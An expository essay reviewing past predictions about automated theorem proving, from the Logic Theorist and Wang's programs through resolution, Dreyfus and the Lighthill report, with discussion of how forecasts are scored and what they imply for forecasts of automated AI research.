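# Past predictions about automated theorem proving and what they imply for forecasts of automated AI research

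## What was predicted and how a prediction can be scored

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Forecasts of its progress are almost as old as the electronic computer, as is the field itself. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (quoted in Dean and Naibo's 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*). No computer did so in that time. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In November 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 2035, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge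 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Within a week Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof found with the company's model, Claude.

Forecasters now also predict when AI research will be automated. We could adjust their dates for the errors people made in predicting automated theorem proving, but whether that is sound depends on exactly what those people predicted and why they were wrong.

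### Proofs that a machine can check

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. The proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and moves to the theorem by steps that fixed rules of inference allow. Take the statement 2 + 2 = 4. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 abbreviates S(0), 2 abbreviates S(1), 3 abbreviates S(2) and 4 abbreviates S(3). Two axioms govern addition:

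- Axiom A: n + 0 = n
- Axiom B: n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The only rule of inference needed is that equals may replace equals. The proof then runs:

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2
2. = S(2 + 1), by axiom B
3. = S(2 + S(0)), by the definition of 1
4. = S(S(2 + 0)), by axiom B
5. = S(S(2)), by axiom A
6. = S(3), by the definition of 3
7. = 4, by the definition of 4

A program can check this by comparing symbols, without understanding numbers. To confirm line 4, it finds the pattern n + S(m) inside line 3, with 2 in place of n and 0 in place of m, and compares the result with axiom B symbol by symbol. *Trusting Computations* (2012) makes the general point that inference rules are simple manipulations of symbols, so applying them and checking their application both require little intelligence.

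A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. Proofs in mathematics journals are not formal. They have to skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, because the full number of steps is enormous. The mathematician Thomas Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about packing spheres, judged it hopeless to write a formal proof by hand for anything but the most trivial theorems (Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*).

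Proof assistants get around this. A person or another program describes the proof at a higher level, the assistant expands the description into primitive steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks them. The kernel of one assistant, HOL Light, had just 430 lines of code when Hales described it, short enough for a person to read and check for mistakes. Lean is the most popular assistant among mathematicians. Its library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Even the Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, depends on only three standard axioms, as Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

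An automated theorem prover has a harder job. It receives the axioms and the statement 2 + 2 = 4 and must find the seven lines by itself. At the first step, for example, it could rewrite the first 2 as S(1), which is allowed but gets it no closer to 4. Proof search means trying sequences of allowed steps until one reaches the theorem. Many writers, including Hales, use "theorem prover" and "proof assistant" interchangeably, and in practice the tools work together. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes programs that call an outside prover and rebuild its output as a Lean proof. The difference between finding and checking still matters for judging predictions. Simon and Newell promised a machine that would find a theorem, so a machine that only checked a theorem found by someone else would not have fulfilled the promise.

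A proof checker is a verifier, meaning anything that reliably tells a correct result from an incorrect one. However, it cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, but a different slip could produce a statement that is true, easy to prove, and not what anyone meant. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main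 theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Kernels can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running a proof through several independently written checkers because they are unlikely to share the same mistake. With that precaution, and a person who has read the statement carefully, mathematics has about as good a verifier as any field could have.

### What automating research would mean

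Research on AI is mostly experimental. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a change to the training data makes a model better at arithmetic. They design and run an experiment that could answer it, perhaps by training two models that differ only in that change. Then they interpret the result, including whether the difference was due to chance, and decide what to try next. Research is automated to the extent that AI systems do this work without people directing them. A system that only writes the code for an experiment automates one stage of AI research. A theorem prover likewise automates one stage of mathematical research, because someone else chooses the theorem.

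Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, for instance by finding a training method that gets the same performance from half the computing power. Alignment research aims to make them do what their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might test whether a model's reports about tasks it failed are honest, or look for a training method that makes them honest. The two fields overlap. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both more useful and more likely to follow instructions. But the two fields could be automated at different times. If capabilities research is automated first, AI systems may become more capable faster than anyone learns to control the systems' goals.

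Forecasters already answer questions about AI's effect on AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted one round of its regular survey of AI specialists to the subject because some experts expect AI-driven improvements to set off an explosion of capabilities, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### How forecasters state a prediction

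Some predictions cannot fail in practice because they give no date or a very wide range of dates. In 1992 the researcher Quaife wrote, in another passage that Dean and Naibo reprint, that Riemann's hypothesis would one day be "fair game for automated reasoning programs", but he gave no date. According to Muehlhauser (2016), John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

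Simon and Newell named a deadline, while the mathematician I. J. Good gave a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. On modern forecasting sites, people assign probabilities across a range of dates, and the site summarises them by the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) concerns the seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. When 17 people had entered forecasts, their median was December 2035. They also gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of one after January 2070, so quoting only "2035" makes the forecast sound much more confident than it was.

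A survey can also fix the date and ask for the probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, covers 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

A question's exact wording can change a forecast by years. Metaculus required an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, while the expert panel accepted substantial assistance. The Riemann proof counts immediately under the panel's wording, but it is debatable whether it counts on Metaculus, because Alpöge guided the early stages. A Metaculus page from late 2025, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, shows a median of June 2035 for the strict question and September 2031 for the next solution of a Millennium problem by anyone.

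### How to score one

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The panel gave a 60% probability to an event that happened in 2026, so it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecaster who had said 10% would score 0.81, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

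Forecasters minimize their expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster gave probability zero to an event that happened.

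Neither rule catches every error. A forecast that an event will happen by a distant date can score well even if the forecaster's timing is badly off. The panel's score of 0.16 looks respectable, but the deadline was 2040 and the event came fourteen years earlier. If the survey had asked about the end of 2026, the same experts would presumably have given a much lower probability and scored much worse.

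A single median is harder to score. Events should come earlier than a good median half the time, so one early proof is weak evidence of bias, and an event in 2026 falls within the 25% probability that Metaculus forecasters had given to dates before 2030. A long run of early events is stronger evidence. If ten medians were all sound and the events were independent, the chance that all ten came early would be 1 in 1,024. But the events were probably not independent. If one advance in AI led to solutions to ten problems within a few months, the forecasters made something closer to one mistake than to ten, and counting ten would overstate their bias.

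Raw hit rates mislead because easy questions inflate them. Someone who predicts sunrise every morning has a perfect record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* therefore argues that forecasters can only be measured against one another on the same questions. Many such comparisons involve superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 and later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well overall.

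The record needs checking before anyone scores it. Online medians go stale because many users enter a number and never return. Mowshowitz concedes that forecasters in November 2026 probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Old predictions can mislead in the opposite direction, because people remember the wildest ones. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is better evidence of what the field expected at the time. In that survey, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

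### Timing, method and meaning

A forecaster can get the method wrong as well as the date. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a small play-money market, at one point gave probabilities of 1.7% for a proof by people alone, 3% for one by an AI model, 20% for one by the two together and 75% for no proof. Few predictions are this explicit, but most assume something about the method, and that assumption can be wrong even when the date is right. Someone who expects success to come from faster search, when it comes from a program that learns from examples, has misjudged the field and will probably misjudge what comes next.

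Third, a prediction can be wrong about what success would mean. Muehlhauser quotes histories of early AI that describe researchers who believed that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Machines did come to beat the best players, but the programs that did so could only play chess. The Riemann proof has started the same kind of argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects its methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also allows that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

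### Carrying an error from one field to another

Muehlhauser's study began from a version of this inference. People had told him that AI had been hyped repeatedly, so current projections were probably too optimistic as well. Applied to the mathematics forecasts of 2026, the same reasoning implies that projections are probably too cautious. The direction of the correction depends on which decades one looks at, which makes this reasoning a poor basis for any correction.

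Forecasters can be well calibrated on average and still be consistently wrong about one subject, so their overall accuracy is not enough to judge a particular forecast. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that collective forecasts mostly matched the rates at which events occurred across 12 domains, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential ones (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)).

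The inference would be justified if the same cause of error affected both forecasts. Perhaps forecasters' dates for the Riemann hypothesis were too late because they underrate how fast AI systems improve at everything. If so, their dates for automated research are probably too late as well. Or perhaps they underrated how much it helps a learning system to have a verifier that marks every attempt correctly using almost no resources. If so, the error is weak evidence about research whose results no program can check. The Riemann forecast would have been wrong in the same way under either explanation.

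## The first provers and the ten-year prediction, 1956 to 1965

Simon and Newell already had a program that proved minor theorems when they predicted that a computer would prove an important one. They had written the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, and described it in July 1956 in *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956). It was the first published theorem prover. Martin Davis had written a program in 1954 that proved theorems about addition, but he did not publish the results, as O'Leary (1991) notes in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*.

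### How the Logic Theorist searched

The program's test problems were theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems in that chapter concern only "not", "or" and "if … then", written ¬, ∨ and →. Theorem 2.45, for example, is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, which means that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.

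The program searched backwards, from the theorem it had to prove towards the axioms and earlier theorems in the book. It first tried substitution, looking for a known theorem that would become the goal when its variables were replaced with other expressions. If that failed, it tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and made A its new goal, because A and A → B together give B. For a goal of the form A → C, it could also use chaining, which meant finding a known theorem A → B and then trying to prove B → C, or finding a known theorem B → C and then trying to prove A → B.

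Detachment and substitution are enough for theorem 2.45:

1. The goal is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p. No earlier theorem turns into it by substitution.
2. An earlier theorem is (a → b) → (¬b → ¬a). With p in place of a and p ∨ q in place of b, its right-hand side is the goal.
3. By detachment, the left-hand side becomes the new goal: p → (p ∨ q).
4. Another earlier theorem is a → (a ∨ b). Substitution turns it into the new goal, which completes the proof.

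Step 2 is the hard part because the goal doesn't identify the right theorem to use. Every theorem that fits produces a new goal, which has its own list of theorems that might fit. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore gave the program heuristics, which are rules for choosing which steps to try first, without guaranteeing success. For instance, the program compared the shape of the goal with that of a known theorem and skipped the theorem if the two looked too different.

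The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It failed on most of the others because it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and had found no proof of theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. One of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Its creators listed the program as a co-author of a short article about the results, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

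### What Simon and Newell predicted

Simon announced the predictions on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the address in early 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Besides the "important new mathematical theorem", they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. They gave all four predictions ten years, until November 1967.

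The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints their reasons at length. Operations research had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most executive decisions are not well structured. Simon argued that researchers now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve ill-structured problems, and that they could program computers to solve them in the same way. His best-documented example was the Logic Theorist. He pointed out that it discovered proofs, while a simple algorithm would be enough to verify them. His other examples included programs that learned to tell two letters apart, designed small electric motors, played fair checkers and composed music. He warned that successful programs of this type were "still very few", and based the ten-year deadline on the pace of research.

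That extrapolates from a handful of programs, most of them very new. None of the evidence involved an important or new theorem. Whitehead and Russell had chosen and proved every theorem on the Logic Theorist's list more than forty years earlier.

Later writers have often misquoted the prediction, some leaving out "important" and others "new". Without "important", the prediction would have come true within a year. In the summer of 1958, a program by the logician Hao Wang worked systematically through combinations of short logical formulas, testing about 14,000 in an hour and finding roughly 1,000 theorems. Presumably nobody had written most of them down before, because nobody had a reason to.

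Other versions of the prediction are stricter than the original. *The new uses of the abstract*, an article in *Fortune* (Boehm, 1958), said the theorem would be one that "never occurred to any human mathematician". A computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then not count, because Riemann thought of the statement. Simon and Newell's phrase "discover and prove" could mean this, or only that the machine finds the proof. People also credit Simon and Newell with predicting a machine as capable as a person within ten years. Simon did say in the address that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but the only timing he gave was "in a visible future".

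Boehm reported that most mathematicians scoffed at the idea of creative mathematics by computer. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND, wrote a sarcastic letter to the journal. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958) offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his opinion of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge.

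Simon never took the predictions back. In an email exchange forty years later, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. A computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before, thirty years after the deadline, and the mathematical prediction also came true decades late. Simon may have meant that the predictions were right about the direction of progress, which they were, but he and Newell had also given a date.

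### Wang's systematic procedures

Wang thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen the wrong method. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes three programs that he wrote for an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1958. The programs used procedures from mathematical logic, rather than imitating people, to break a statement into simpler and simpler parts. Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had developed these procedures around 1930.

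The procedure works on lines of the form "left ⇒ right", meaning that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. It proves theorem 2.45 like this:

1. ¬(P ∨ Q) ⇒ ¬P is the theorem to prove.
2. ⇒ ¬P, P ∨ Q. An expression can cross the arrow if it loses its "not".
3. P ⇒ P ∨ Q, by the same rule in the other direction.
4. P ⇒ P, Q. On the right, a comma already means "or".

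P now appears on both sides, so the line is true whatever P and Q are. At each step, the program found the first logical symbol in the line and applied the one rule for removing it, so it never had to choose a step. Every new line had one fewer logical symbol, so the process had to end. If the original statement was false, the last lines gave a counterexample.

The results were much better than the Logic Theorist's:

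| | Logic Theorist | Wang's first program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |

The program proved about 220 statements from the first five chapters in 37 minutes. It spent less than three of those minutes on the proofs and the rest on reading and printing. The next five chapters add "all", "some" and equality. Wang counted 158 theorems there, and his third program proved 139 of them. By November 1959 an improved version could prove all 158 in about four minutes.

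Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by estimating that an automatic procedure would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang objected that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure. His own proved the same theorem in less than a quarter of a second of computing time. He expected people to call the comparison unfair, and to some extent it was, because his program and the Logic Theorist ran on different computers, and Newell, Shaw and Simon were also using theirs to study how people solve problems. But they had presented these theorems as a demonstration of what heuristics could do, and a method without heuristics did far better.

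This did not settle which method would work on important theorems. Wang's procedure is guaranteed to finish only on certain kinds of statements, and no such procedure exists for number theory as a whole. He accepted that heuristics, which he preferred to call strategies, might be more useful there. Even on simple statements his method could be slow, because some rules split a line into two. A theorem with 13 uses of "if and only if" had a proof of about 16,000 lines, an early case of the combinatorial explosion that later held the field back.

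Wang also found, to his surprise, that every theorem in the five chapters of *Principia* that use "all" and "some" belonged to a small class for which a simple procedure always gives an answer. Logicians had not realized this. The theorems were therefore easier for a machine than they looked, and proving all of them was weaker evidence of progress than it seemed.

His own forecast was optimistic but had no date. He thought the field could lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". He expected machines to become useful to mathematicians sooner by filling in and checking outlines of known proofs than by proving new theorems, and he named textbooks on number theory and calculus that he wanted to start with. Proof assistants now do much of this filling in and checking. He also expected choosing interesting theorems to be harder to automate than proving them.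 The program that generated its own theorems had printed so many that he did not try to analyze them.

Wang was more cautious in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* covers two lectures in which he called the results "slight so far, but better than I expected". He quoted a colleague's comparison of thinking machines to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists never found, though their search was of some use to chemistry.

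### Robinson's resolution rule

To use a statement about all numbers x, a prover must choose a number or expression to substitute for x. Wang's third program tried the possibilities one at a time. One theorem in *Principia* had 27, and statements that contain functions can have infinitely many. Wang noticed that a program could instead compare the two sides of a line and pick the substitution that made them match. In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson made matching part of a single rule of inference, which he called resolution.

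Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of simple statements, or their negations, joined by "or". Suppose the clauses are "A or X" and "not A or Y". If A is true, the second clause requires Y. If A is false, the first requires X. Either way "X or Y" holds, so resolution produces it as a new clause.

A resolution prover assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose we want to prove that 12 is even, knowing that 12 is a multiple of 4 and that all multiples of 4 are even. The three clauses are:

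1. x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even. (This is the negation of what we want to prove.)

"x is even" in clause 1 matches "12 is even", which clause 3 denies, if x is 12. Resolving the two clauses removes that part and leaves a fourth clause:

4. 12 is not a multiple of 4.

Clauses 2 and 4 contradict each other, and resolving them leaves an empty clause, which cannot be true. The assumption that 12 is not even must therefore be wrong. The program did not have to try 1, 2, 3 and so on for x, because the match gave 12 directly.

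Robinson proved that this one rule is enough. If a set of clauses contains a contradiction, some sequence of resolution steps reaches the empty clause, and a program that tries all the sequences systematically will find it. This raised hopes for a general theorem prover. Researchers could write the axioms of geometry or algebra as clauses and give them to the same program, without designing new methods for each subject as Newell, Shaw and Simon had done for logic. Faster computers and good advice about which clauses to resolve first might make the search fast enough. But Robinson's result gives no useful limit on how long the search takes, and the search may never stop if the statement is not a theorem.

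### How optimistic the field was

Others shared Simon and Newell's optimism. Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, and found that some of the founders expected machines with general intelligence within a few decades. But he also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype, partly by quoting it out of context.

One of his examples is Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Simon went on to predict that people would keep their advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and services that involve meeting customers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant human-level AI. I. J. Good's guesses need less interpretation:

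| Year of guess | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The descriptions of the event differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. In 1962 Good expected the event in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected it in 24, so he was at least revising his forecast in the right direction.

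In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the earliest that Muehlhauser knows of, the largest group expected human-level systems to take more than 50 years. The median answer fell among the 32% who chose 20 to 50 years, so it was between 1992 and 2022. That is far more cautious than Simon's or Good's predictions, but the survey came five years after Simon and Newell's deadline had passed, and some of the respondents had probably learned from that failed prediction.

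There is little evidence from the 1950s. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser sorted by author, only five are by the earliest AI scientists. Most early papers in the field contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, in which case the surviving predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

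### What a careful forecaster knew in 1958

*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013) warns against thinking that the failure of the ten-year prediction was obvious in advance. It examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers, experts with a thoughtful plan, hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do, so it was reasonable to expect that easier-looking tasks would follow. But it was just as reasonable to think that researchers had solved the easy problems first. The paper concludes that the proposal needed more humility, though nobody then had solid grounds for calling the tasks infeasible.

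A forecaster in 1958 was in much the same position with theorem proving. Progress was fast. The Logic Theorist was two years old, and before the end of the year Wang had a program that could prove every theorem the Logic Theorist had failed on. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected impressive theorems soon. But programs had proved only elementary theorems, and none that mathematicians wanted to know. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who created the Logic Theorist, had estimated that blind search would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, which has a proof of a few lines. An important theorem might need a proof hundreds of times longer, and there was no evidence that heuristics could shorten the search enough to find it.

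The critics scoffed at the idea, which gave forecasters no way to tell whether it would take ten years, take forty or never happen. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique of early AI methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but Dreyfus did not publish it until 1965. Muehlhauser is also not certain that it would have persuaded him at the time.

Simon and Newell wrote that a computer "will" prove the theorem. Taken literally, as a probability of 100%, that prediction gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A careful forecaster who found their evidence exciting but thin might have stated a probability of 30% instead, which would have scored 0.09.

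## The combinatorial explosion argument and its modern form

Simon and Newell's deadline passed in November 1967 without a computer proving an important theorem. Critics already had an explanation that did not depend on the limits of the computers of the day. The number of step sequences a program might have to try grows exponentially with the length of the proof, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. Logicians and computer scientists have since proved exact versions of this claim. Dean and Naibo (2024) used those results in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* to argue that AI would not make open questions much easier to settle.

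### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a program can take any of b steps at each point of its search, where b is called the branching factor, and the shortest proof has d steps. Each of the b choices for the first step can be followed by any of b choices for the second, and so on, which makes b^d sequences of length d. With b = 10 and d = 20, there are 10^20 sequences, and a program that tries a million a second needs about three million years to try them all.

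| Situation | Sequences to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A million sequences a second | 10^20 | 3 million years |
| A computer 1,000 times as fast | 10^20 | 3,000 years |
| Original computer, but someone supplies the statement halfway through the proof | 2 × 10^10 | Under 6 hours |
| Original computer, but a guide rules out 8 of the 10 steps at each point | 2^20, or about a million | 1 second |

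Faster hardware does little to extend an exhaustive search. If there are ten options at each step, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search all sequences of 23 steps in the time the slower one takes to search all sequences of 20, because 1,000 is 10^3. In general, a computer k times as fast adds log k / log b steps, where b is the number of options at each step. If computers double in speed every two years and b is 10, each extra step takes more than six years of progress, and 70 years of progress adds about ten steps.

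Guidance helps far more, but it can discard the right step. If it keeps the right step 95% of the time at each choice, it keeps every step of a proof with 20 such choices only 36% of the time. A correct intermediate statement, or lemma, carries no such risk, but someone has to think of it.

Real searches are more complicated than this. Different sequences of steps can lead to the same formula, which reduces the work. In a resolution prover, each new clause can combine with all the earlier ones, so the number of options grows as the search goes on. The combinatorial explosion remains despite these complications, and few people in the field disputed that. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build a good enough method for guiding the search.

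### Dreyfus on what programs lacked

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programmed rules could avoid the explosion. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) named three human abilities that digital programs leave out. "Fringe consciousness" is a vague awareness of a whole situation, which lets a chess player focus on one part of the board without listing the moves everywhere else. "Essence/accident discrimination" is the ability to distinguish the features of a problem that matter from those that do not. "Ambiguity tolerance" is the ability to understand an unclear expression from its context without first working through every possible meaning. If mathematicians think this way, they avoid the explosion because they never consider most of the available steps.

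Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types. He thought people could program two of them, because those two did not need abilities such as intuition. Significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* puts theorem proving in both groups. Programs can handle it where a mechanical procedure exists, as in the logic that Wang automated, but otherwise it also takes intuition.

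The paper started a bitter argument, partly about Simon's ten-year prediction. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In a chapter headed "Liars?", he considered whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties and implied that the prediction had almost come true.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly prescient for someone with no background in AI. He had noticed a cycle in which early successes led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He also saw how hard it would be for computers to handle ambiguous language. But he took his conclusions to extremes. He thought that "the boundary may be near" and did not foresee that researchers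 would invent ways around the obstacles he described.

Armstrong and colleagues do not blame the computer scientists of 1965 for finding Dreyfus implausible, since he was contradicting experts in a field that was not his own. But they think the experts should have allowed that he might be partly right, and watched to see whether the cycle continued.

On theorem proving, Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not match a mathematician's sense of what to try, but wrong that matching it would take a different kind of computer. The systems that proved major theorems in 2026 run on digital computers and learned what to try from data and practice.

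### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who worked outside AI, to survey the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

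Lighthill singled out "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to prove theorems by running the general procedures of mathematical logic on a computer. Lighthill reported that the researchers most involved were by then emphasizing that the explosion had rapidly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful machines, and that only heuristic methods had worked.

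Lighthill did not think heuristics rescued the field's larger ambitions. He defined a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem in question. The best chess programs played like English county club players, and he credited the people who had worked out how to evaluate a position. In his view, the computer contributed only "its speed, reliability and biddability". If people always have to supply the guidance, a program cannot go far beyond what they already know.

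McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He thought Lighthill had misunderstood the chess programs. They usually made mistakes because they had not examined the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the final position, so choosing what to search mattered more than evaluating the results.

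McCarthy did not claim that programs could already acquire such guidance for themselves. He reported that most AI researchers thought they first needed better ways to represent knowledge in a computer. He expected someone to eventually find an adequate general scheme, but wished that the inventors of new schemes "would express their hopes in a more guarded form". He lost a £250 bet that chess programs would get past amateur level by 1978.

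Donald Michie, who had founded a machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, complained in his published comment that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, including Robinson, the inventor of resolution. Michie also listed the field's techniques for controlling search. One was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program abandon a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. If the program examines the best moves first, looking d moves ahead takes about 2 × b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. With b = 10 and d = 20, that is 20 billion instead of 10^20, and the program chooses an equally good move. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same effort.

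Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. He reported that people who had studied the evidence thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge by then. Other scientists had written to him about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. His cautious forecast was more accurate. For mathematics, he expected progress to come from "far more detailed observation of how mathematicians actually prove theorems". Training a model on a large collection of human proofs is one way to do that, though he probably had something else in mind.

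Historians disagree about the report's effects. Muehlhauser cites one history in which the report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and another that dates the "boomtimes" of AI from about 1975.

### Limits that people have proved

Lighthill argued from experience, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved a more general limit in 1936. No program can decide, for every statement and set of axioms in first-order logic, whether the statement follows from the axioms.

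In modern terms, Turing's reasoning starts by assuming a program H that correctly determines whether any other program will eventually stop. Given H, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it reads its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D reads its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to translate "this program stops" into a logical formula that is provable exactly when the program stops. A program that could decide whether any formula is provable could therefore be used to build H, so it cannot exist either.

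The mathematician G. H. Hardy had welcomed the idea that no mechanical set of rules could solve every mathematical problem before it was proved. If such rules existed, he wrote in 1929, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

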